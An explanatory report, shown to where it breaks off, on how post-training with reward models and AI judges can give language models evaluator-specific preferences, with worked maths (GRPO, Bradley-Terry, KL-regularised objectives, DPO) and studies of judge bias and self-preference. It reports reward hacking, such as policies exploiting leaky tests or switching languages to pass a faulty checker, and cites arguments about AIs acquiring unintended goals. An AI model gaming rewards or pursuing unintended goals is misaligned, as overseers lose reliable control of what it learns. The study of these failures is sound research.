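# Whether AI Agents Trained on Evaluator Feedback Develop Preferences That Other Agents Do Not Share

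## How a model learns preferences from an evaluator

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Its developer then adjusts it in a second phase, called post-training, which relies largely on feedback. The model writes answers, an evaluator scores or ranks them, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. The evaluator used to be a person or a statistical model of many people's choices. Now it is often another language model, because human judgement is too expensive to collect at scale, as Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. An evaluator of this kind might pass on its own preferences to the model it grades. If each developer's evaluator favours slightly different answers, models from different developers might write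 differently and judge work by different standards, and agents built on them might then cooperate badly.

### Sampling, scoring and updating

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), draws one, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore yield many answers. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, call such a model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs. Training a policy makes some outputs more likely and others less likely.

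*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) starts with the simplest procedure, rejection sampling. The current model generates several answers to a prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. A ranker keeps the best one or the best few and discards the rest, and the model is then trained to imitate the answers that were kept. This is useful because picking the best of several answers takes much less work than writing a good one. However, the ranker's choices become the training data, including any choices that have nothing to do with quality.

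Reinforcement learning also uses the bad answers. The algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored above a baseline and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with ordinary fine-tuning on examples, which updates a model token by token. Feedback training works on whole responses and signals that one is better than another. Lambert also describes preference training as largely a matter of style, such as tone, format, and other qualities that people recognise but find hard to specify. If evaluators do have tastes in wording, a model is likely to pick them up here.

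One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), takes its baseline from the attempts themselves. The model makes $G$ attempts at one prompt, the evaluator gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the algorithm standardises each score within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An attempt with a positive $A_i$ becomes more likely and one with a negative $A_i$ less likely. (Patel's version subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.) Subtracting the mean cancels any bias that applies equally to all attempts, such as an evaluator's general generosity, but not a bias that favours some attempts over others. Suppose four equally good attempts score 7, 7, 7 and 7.5, and the last scores higher only because it contains a phrase the evaluator favours. The standardised scores are about −0.58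 for the first three and +1.73 for the fourth. If the bonus were 0.05 instead of 0.5, these standardised scores would be the same, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion. In real groups the attempts also differ in quality, which widens the spread and reduces the effect of the phrase.

### Reward models

Where do the scores come from? People find it easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one, so developers usually collect comparisons and convert them into scores afterwards. The standard conversion is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as follows, for a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

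$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, a hidden score. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 0.5 higher than the other's wins about 62% of the time, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins about 88%.

A reward model is trained to supply $r$ for any answer. Developers commonly build one by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with a part that produces a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make the choices annotators made as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues point out that, if the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, this amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Any feature that regularly distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones therefore gains weight,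 whether or not anyone would defend it as a mark of quality. They also stress that comparisons determine only differences in reward. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model that can follow instructions, fits a reward model to human comparisons, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

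### Feedback from other models

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the same training process but replaces some or all of the human labels with labels from a language model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without collecting any human labels for harm, so they instead wrote 16 principles, in what they call an ad hoc way, and called the set a "constitution".

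Training had two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only for helpfulness answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The researchers had the assistant criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it, repeating this to get four revisions per prompt. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote a pair of answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received both answers as options A and B, along with one of the principles, such as an instruction to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's probabilities for A and B became the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture, and then followed the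 same steps as in RLHF.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than models trained on human feedback. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its labels were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. They also found that over-trained models added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to hostile prompts. This is an early example of reward making a phrase common, but the reward model had also learned from human helpfulness labels, so it is unclear which evaluator was responsible.

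Training on AI feedback spread because it was cheap and seemed to work almost as well as training on human feedback. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared policies trained on AI and on human comparisons. Human evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to those of a model with only supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time, and the human-trained policy's 73% of the time. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred the AI-trained one 50% of the time on summarisation and 52% on helpful dialogue. Both policies wrote longer answers than the fine-tuned baseline, which may have raised their win rates against it. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and a label from a strong model less than a cent.

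From here on, a judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare other models' outputs. It can label pairs of outputs for training a reward model, as in constitutional AI, or score each attempt directly during reinforcement learning. Several groups have released models built for judging, but Lambert finds few of them in documented training recipes and thinks most developers do well enough with a leading general-purpose model. Different developers' systems could become less alike if each developer uses its own model as the judge, and more alike if they all use the same outside model.

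Much judging in 2026 uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for one prompt or one type of prompt. Developers use them where no program can check the answer, as it can for a sum or a piece of code. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Five of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as requiring exactly five distinct artefacts. The other five are principles, such as using "informative and engaging language that stimulates curiosity". A judge has much more room for taste in deciding whether language is engaging than in counting artefacts. A language model often writes the rubric as well, so its leanings could affect the choice of criteria before grading starts.

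*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run with data drawn from a set of 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria, and a Gemini model as judge. Judging cost about 12 dollars for fifty training steps. The average rubric score in training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. The policy barely moved from its starting point, and the length of its answers showed no trend, so training against a judge does not always visibly change a model's habits. Rubric training typically relies on a single fixed judge, which *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes as an implementation detail that earlier work took for granted.

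A judge can also influence individual passages as well as the overall score. Lambert describes how the software company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5. A model checked the attempts against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint where it found a bug, and the policy then learned to do without the hint.

### What the training optimises

A policy trained on reward alone may drift a long way from sensible text and exploit weaknesses in the evaluator. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\pi$ for the policy in training, and leave out the prompt for brevity. The objective is to maximise

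$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the new policy's outputs. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new policy favours outputs that were rare under the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets how much weight reward gets relative to the divergence. At $\beta = 0$ the best policy is the starting model unchanged, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity only reward matters. Notation varies between papers. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, $\beta$ multiplies the divergence, so it is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ used here.

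This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Gather the two terms of $J$ under one logarithm and substitute $\pi^*$, which gives

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

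The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Control theorists had it by the mid-2000s, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the literature on language models largely rediscovered it.

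Suppose, for example, that a phrase appears in 1% of a model's outputs, the evaluator gives outputs containing it 0.5 extra reward but otherwise scores outputs with and without it the same, and $\beta$ is 2. The formula then multiplies the probability of each output with the phrase by $e^{2 \times 0.5} = e \approx 2.72$ relative to the others. The odds of the phrase rise from 1:99 to 2.72:99, and its frequency rises from 1% to about 2.7%.

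The penalty slows this shift but does not block it. Moving from 1% to 2.7% raises the average reward by about 0.0084 and the penalty by about 0.0048, so the objective still increases. Stronger pressure raises the phrase's share of outputs to 6.9% at $\beta = 4$ and 60% at $\beta = 10$.

Dandapanthula and colleagues study the same arithmetic in a toy model. A starting model produces bad outputs with a small probability $\epsilon$, and a judge mistakenly gives them a bonus $\gamma$. Bad outputs make up half of the total once $\beta$ equals $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, which is about 9.2 for the phrase above ($\epsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.5$). They also show why testing might miss the judge's mistake. If a bad output should lose one point, the judge's average error over ordinary outputs from the starting model is only 0.015. The error on each bad output is large, but a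 small sample will rarely contain one.

Real training only approximates the formula, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the exponential solution an idealised form of this kind of reinforcement learning. A training run takes many small steps based on sampled outputs. With eight attempts per prompt, a phrase that appears in 1% of outputs turns up in about 8% of groups, and its bonus has no direct effect in the others. The calculation also covers only one round of training. A later round that starts from the new policy would multiply the odds again.

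The same solution leads to another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dispenses with the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ plus a constant. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constant cancels, since only differences in reward count:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

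DPO adjusts $\pi$ directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) reports that DPO needs less computation and trains more stably than the older pipeline, and that it matches or exceeds that pipeline's results on summarisation and sentiment control. DPO still depends on an evaluator, because someone or something chose the winner in each pair. If those choices favour a phrase, the DPO objective rewards learning that bias, just as the objective for training a reward model does.

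### Noise and bias in feedback

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Patel draws the same contrast. Noise here means errors whose direction varies from one comparison to the next, and bias means errors that consistently lean the same way.

Suppose half of a pool of human annotators like the phrase worth 0.5 extra reward by that amount, and the other half dislike it equally. When two answers are otherwise equal, the one with the phrase wins half the time overall, and a reward model fitted to the pooled choices learns no preference for or against it. If a single judge who consistently likes the phrase by the same amount labels everything instead, the answer with the phrase wins about 62% of comparisons. That is about 6,200 wins in 10,000 comparisons, and chance typically moves the count by only 50 or so either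 way. With more labels from the same judge, the reward model estimates that preference more precisely.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves, for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, that averaging over more samples reduces the variance caused by noisy rewards but does not remove systematic reward bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that reward models, as neural networks, often tolerate much random mislabelling but are likely to learn errors that consistently lean in one direction, and that optimising a policy can then make those errors more visible.

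That second paper is about human raters, though, which is a reason to read Lambert's rule as describing a difference of degree. People who work under the same conditions can share a bias. In earlier work by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant became evasive. Judges, in turn, can be noisy. *Judging the Judges* cites studies in which a single judge's results varied with the random seed.

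A steady error also has to be one that the policy can act on if it is to shape the policy's preferences. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, but the policy does not control the order, and developers can largely cancel the effect by asking twice with the order swapped. A policy can always write more, though, and *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) warns that a judge that favours long answers can train a model to give needlessly long ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty automatic checkers, finds more generally that systematic errors behave much like noise when a policy cannot turn them into reward. In one case it covers, leaky tests for programming exercises inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on unseen problems. In another, a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the policy learned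 to answer in Chinese.

One defence is to vary the evaluator. Bai and colleagues drew one of their 16 principles at random for each label, and found that this gave a more robust reward model than using a single principle throughout. This averages out quirks in the wording of any one principle, but the same feedback model applied all 16, so any bias in that model would remain. *Judging the Judges* goes further by using several judges inside the training loop and treating their disagreement as part of the signal, but this can cancel only biases that the judges do not share.

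## What makes a preference idiosyncratic

In this report, an idiosyncratic preference is a stable tendency to choose or favour something that a specified group of other agents does not favour. Such a preference can set one developer's models apart from another's, whereas a bias that all judges share cannot, because it pushes every model the same way.

### Three senses of preference

A language model can show a preference in at least three ways: it may produce some kinds of output more often than others, pick one option over another when offered both, or give some outputs higher scores when acting as a judge. All three are patterns of behaviour, so researchers can study them without deciding whether the model feels anything.

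*Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the two often diverge. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, then did the version it chose. Models chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.

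A preference also has to be stable to count. Several of the 20 models strongly favored whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order and estimated this effect separately, so that they would not mistake it for a preference for certain tasks.

The three senses can disagree because training on one kind of prompt does not determine a model's behaviour on another. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers changes how it writes. It may also change how the model grades other answers, but it does not have to. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious work, but the models avoid it when they have a choice. In another case, what models wrote matched what they chose. The researchers let models write whatever they liked, then built questions that would call for similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these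 questions to all the types of question that people had asked.

The larger claim uses "preference" in more than one sense. An evaluator's preference appears in its scores, and training turns it into a writing habit in the model. But cooperation between agents depends largely on what they choose and which work they accept. A model could learn its evaluator's favourite phrases without learning the standards its evaluator uses to judge work.

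### The population

A preference is idiosyncratic only relative to a population. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Citing examples collected by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, they describe prose by OpenAI's GPT-5 that other language models rate as delightful but Yudkowsky and Soares consider terrible. If they are right, the taste is unusual among human readers but ordinary among language models. For coordination between AI agents, the relevant population is the other agents a model will work with.

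### Shared judgement, particular taste and noise

The score that judge $j$ gives to answer $y$ can be split as follows:

$$s_j(y) = m(y) + g_j + t_j(y) + e$$

Here $m(y)$ is the average score a panel of judges gives the answer, the part all judges share. The next two terms are specific to the judge. Its generosity, $g_j$, is how far its scores are above or below the panel's in general, and its taste, $t_j(y)$, is how much more or less it likes this answer than the panel does after accounting for generosity. The last term, $e$, is noise, which changes each time the same judge scores the same answer.

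Take three invented judges who score three answers to one prompt, repeating the exercise until the noise averages out:

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 7 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Correct, with a metaphor | 9 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Wrong | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

All three judges rank the wrong answer last, so they share that preference. Judge A's scores average one point above the panel's, so its expected score for the answer with the metaphor is 8. It gives a 9, so its idiosyncratic preference for that answer is +1. For B and C, the figure is −0.5 each.

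GRPO, the algorithm that standardises scores within a group of attempts, turns A's scores into 0, +1.22 and −1.22. It turns both B's and C's scores into +1.02, +0.34 and −1.36, even though C scores every attempt one point lower, because standardising removes differences in overall generosity. A model that learns from A is pushed towards metaphors, one that learns from B or C is pushed towards plain writing, and all of them learn to avoid the wrong answer.

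Noise could still make two training runs diverge by chance. But it would be just as likely to do so if both runs used the same judge, so it can't explain why one developer's models would resemble each other and differ from everyone else's. Taste is the only term in the formula that can explain that pattern.

The split also depends on which judges are on the panel. Without Judge A, the other two differ only in generosity, and their mild dislike of metaphors becomes part of the common score. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *CyclicJudge* about their statistical model, in which any bias that all the judges share becomes part of the panel's average. Their model has a term for each judge's generosity but leaves taste in the remainder, together with noise. That suits their purpose of ranking models fairly, but it does not isolate taste, which matters most for training.

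Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had models from seven developers score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on thirteen measures, with identical instructions. Differences between transcripts on which the models agreed, the shared part, made up 34.4% of the variation in scores. Another 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores than others overall. The remaining 32.2%, which includes noise, came from particular models reacting differently to particular transcripts. The shared part was 74% for sentiment but only 13% for integrity. Even with a clear rule, which told the models to count names, dates and other specific terms and divide by the length of the text, it was only 4%. The models were measuring corporate language, not choosing between answers to a prompt, so these proportions may not carry over to training.

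Separating a judge's taste from noise requires having it score the same answer repeatedly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two small OpenAI models as judges 50 times on each of 29 questions, and found that 44.7% of the variation in scores came from the same judge changing its score for the same answer. A single score from judges like these is therefore weak evidence of their tastes. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, three judges differed from one another two to four times as much as each differed from itself over ten runs. But some of that gap exists because some judges score more generously than others. On one measure, Mistral Large 3 gave an average of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini 0.823.

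*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for stable tastes. In the study, 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and detail. When two judges disagreed about which answer was better, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which had more of a given attribute. This figure excludes two judges with a severe position bias. For one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, but all 19 found the same plan more specific.

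Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. When they split the data in half, a judge's weights in one half closely matched its weights in the other, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986. The average correlation between different judges was only 0.609. One of Google's Gemma models gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and an older one gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. These weights summarise the judges' choices and may not reflect how the models reach them, but noise would not produce such consistent differences.

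Judges can agree closely on a benchmark and still differ in their preferences. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on legal tasks at the level of a magistrate, four judges ranked the competing models almost identically (a concordance of 0.984, where 1 is perfect). But a ranking of models averages over many answers, whereas training compares individual answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that 74% of the variation in a judge's scores came from differences between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the judge's scores correlated at only 0.27 with the reference scores.

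Disagreement with other judges does not necessarily show an idiosyncratic preference. Zhu and colleagues had five models judge one another on 80 conversations, and Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place under its own judgement but came last in the panel's average. It scored itself about 1.15 points higher than its general leniency as a judge and the panel's opinion would predict, which looks like a strong preference for its own work. But Qwen gave all five models averages between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may simply be bad at telling good answers from poor ones.

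### Hard cases

Suppose every judge favours long answers, so training makes every developer's models wordier. The resulting bias may be harmful, but it is idiosyncratic only in comparison with readers who want short answers, because the models all share it. Preferences about length may be less uniform than this example assumes. Cao and colleagues found that the wordier answer tended to win in one public preference dataset and lose in another.

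A developer may also deliberately give its model an unusual persona, such as a blunt and dry manner. The persona is still idiosyncratic if other models do not share it, because the definition does not depend on intention. However, a developer that chose a persona can describe it to others and perhaps offer a way to switch it off. A manner that disappears when a user asks for a different tone is a weaker preference than one that persists.

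A phrase that a model repeats without anyone having intended it also counts as an idiosyncratic preference if other models use it less. But the preference may appear only in the model's own writing. The same model might not favor the phrase when it compares two texts by other writers. In that case, the habit is part of the model's writing style and isn't evidence of the standards it uses to judge texts.

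A preference can be idiosyncratic and still be sound. If only one model checks whether a cited source supports the claim attached to it, its standard meets the definition of idiosyncratic, though the other models would do better to adopt it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a similar case, in which three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. On the contested answers, one examiner read the grading rules differently from the other two. None of the 26 models reproduced the minority reading, and 22 of them scored in or near the majority's range. A model that did learn the minority reading would look like an outlier, and a panel that averaged its judges' scores would treat the reading as an error, whether or not it was the better one.

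### Why finite feedback leaves room for different preferences

The problem philosophers call underdetermination is a theoretical reason to expect models to acquire preferences that nobody chose. Any finite set of feedback fits many preference functions, which give the same results on the training examples but different results elsewhere.

A small example shows how it works. Let a reward model score answers by accuracy and confidence of tone, with weights $a$ and $1-a$. Suppose that in every training comparison the winner leads by the same amount $d$ on both. The difference in reward is then

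$$a\,d + (1-a)\,d = d$$

whatever $a$ is, so no amount of data of this kind can distinguish $a = 0.9$ from $a = 0.1$. Now take a new pair in which one answer leads by 1 on accuracy and trails by 1 on confidence. The difference becomes $2a - 1$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first reward model prefers the more accurate answer with probability 69%, and the second with probability 31%. Comparisons in which accuracy and confidence part would settle the matter, but real text has far more features than any dataset can separate.

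On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an AI might not pursue what its training rewarded. They imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to favour smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and any of these preferences would get the barn painted. Its behaviour in a new setting would depend on which of them it had acquired. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for reproducing, yet most humans have little interest in sperm and egg banks.

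Two further pages extend this to differences between AIs. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* predicts that when a future AI begins to modify itself, small twists in its thinking could let "all sorts of idiosyncratic preferences" win out. *What if there are lots of different AIs?* imagines a thousand AIs that "all care about slightly different weird ends" to argue that having many AIs would not by itself protect humanity.

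The barn example shows that a trained preference may differ from the intended one. It does not show that two trained models will differ from each other, since every barn painter might end up liking smooth arm movements.

Critics of the argument have good reason to say that models may share even the preferences that feedback does not determine. When feedback is consistent with several functions, which one a model learns depends on its earlier training and on which functions the learning method finds more easily. Developers use overlapping collections of human text and broadly similar methods, so their models may well learn similar functions. Wang and colleagues found an aversion to tedium in models from different developers, although it is hard to explain by what developers reward. Other models' admiration for GPT-5's prose also suggests shared preferences, although Yudkowsky and Soares offer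 that prose as evidence of how alien AI minds are.

Other replies question whether the selected functions would be so strange. The *AI Goals Forecast* from AI 2027, a project that forecasts AI development, accepts that many substitute goals would earn high reward in training, but asks why a model would not learn the intended goals, which would also earn high reward. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that even a model with many strange drives could behave acceptably outside training, much as image classifiers work reliably enough despite making mistakes no person would. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object more broadly that the book relies on vague theory and parables instead of evidence.

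Feedback does not fully determine a model's preferences, so two models can diverge even when trained on identical feedback. This alone seems a weak reason to expect models with mutually alien preferences, because developers share data and methods. That objection has less force where developers' practices differ, such as in their choice of evaluator. An evaluator with its own tastes gives different feedback, which is a more specific reason to expect one developer's models to diverge from another's.

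### The claim in five premises

The full claim, that training on evaluator feedback gives agents unshared preferences that make them cooperate badly, needs five things to be true:

1. Developers' evaluators differ in taste, beyond differences in generosity and noise.
2. Training passes these differences on to the models.
3. The differences persist or grow through further training and later generations of models.
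4. Developers' models consequently end up with preferences that the other models they work with do not share.
5. These unshared preferences harm coordination.

The argument depends on five premises, and any of them could be false. Developers might all use the same outside judge, or other rewards might outweigh the judge's tastes. Later training might erase the effects of earlier training, and models that learn from one another's outputs might become more similar. Even lasting differences could be harmless, since an agent can ignore a partner's favourite phrase more easily than it can work with a partner that follows a different convention. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

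Models could also develop unshared preferences for reasons unrelated to evaluators, such as different pretraining data or an intended persona. Mixed teams might then fail in the way the claim predicts, but changing the evaluators would not help.

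## Where evaluators get their own preferences

The stable attribute weights that Cao and colleagues measured give some support to the first premise, that developers' evaluators differ in taste, but they do not show where the differences come from. Reward models and judges usually start out as pretrained language models, so they may have preferences that did not come from feedback.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

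Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading open-weight reward models, whose parameters anyone can download. Six were built on Meta's Llama 3 series and four on Google's Gemma 2. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one favored variations of "Freedom".

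To test whether this result held more broadly, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Scoring a whole vocabulary 54 times would have taken too much computation, so they scored only words from two lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers agency, or the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, or relationships with others ("friends", "love"). The other covers five moral themes, such as care and authority.

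When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, which the researchers call medium, measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

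The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. A preference for certain words alone would have raised their scores under both questions, so the reversal suggests a difference in values. Among the five moral themes, only care clearly reversed. The gaps for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction under both questions, so they may reflect a preference for certain words. The difference between the models is also relative, because both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged 5 and none.

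The researchers then looked for the same gap in the language models the evaluators were built on. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns from the agency and communion list as answers to the same questions. The gap appeared both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in those that were only pretrained, so it began before either developer's post-training.

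They also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. DPO's formula for the reward, based on the log ratio of two models' probabilities, works for any two models, whether or not anyone trained one from the other. It gives the reward that would turn the first into the second. However, the plain log ratio exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ under the first model and $q$ under the second:

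$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

A junk token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of only about 0.0000035. A word that rises from 20% to 40% has a smaller log ratio, 0.69, but a much larger weighted score, 0.21. In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens, and "Love" scored second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that the researchers tried, and the gap mostly widened with model size.

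Finally, they trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data helped, but mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

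Data did not always have this effect. A reward model built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model remained even with the most data. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model from another research group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. But that group's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it might also preserve the base model's biases.

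Two developers could therefore buy the same human labels and still get evaluators with different preferences. The controlled runs used small models and tested only agency and communion, mostly through one-word answers, so they don't show how much a base model affects judgements of a long report or a piece of code.

A developer might also pass on another model's preferences to its judge by training the judge on that model's labels. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that models fine-tuned only on another model's labels for ordinary tasks took on that model's value preferences.

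### Equal accuracy, different preferences

Finite feedback doesn't fully determine preferences, so two reward models can have different preferences and still do equally well in testing. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in reward models at Google in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of a language model, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again varying the seed, to produce 25 reward models for each task. They repeated this process at three model sizes.

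On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 outputs more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more.

Training a policy with one reward model made the disagreement among the reward models worse. The policy moved towards outputs that its own reward model scored highly, and these were increasingly unlike the text on which all the reward models had learned to agree. Eisenstein and colleagues describe the policy as highly tuned to the preferences of the reward model used to train it.

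These differences came from chance, so they do not show that one developer's evaluators share a preference. They could still lead to differences between developers if each developer uses a single reward model for every policy.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found the same problem in finished evaluators. Three of the four it compared favoured longer answers, while the fourth, a Skywork model, did not. It warns that choosing a judge by its accuracy against human labels can hide such idiosyncrasies.

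### Self-preference

A judge's preferences matter most for the claim when they favour the judge's own kind of writing, because each developer's evaluator might then strengthen tendencies its models already have. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own answers self-preference. Some early studies only counted how often a judge chose its own answers, which confuses bias with merit, since a strong model should win often. Later studies looked at cases where the judge chose its own answer even though that answer was wrong or inferior.

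Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that this still leaves another explanation. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be bad at judging solutions to it, and so vote for a wrong answer without caring who wrote it. Their control keeps the question and the competing answer the same but replaces the judge's own failed answer with another model's failed answer. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the failed answer, self-preference is the difference

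$$\Delta = s(\text{own failed answer}) - s(\text{another model's failed answer})$$

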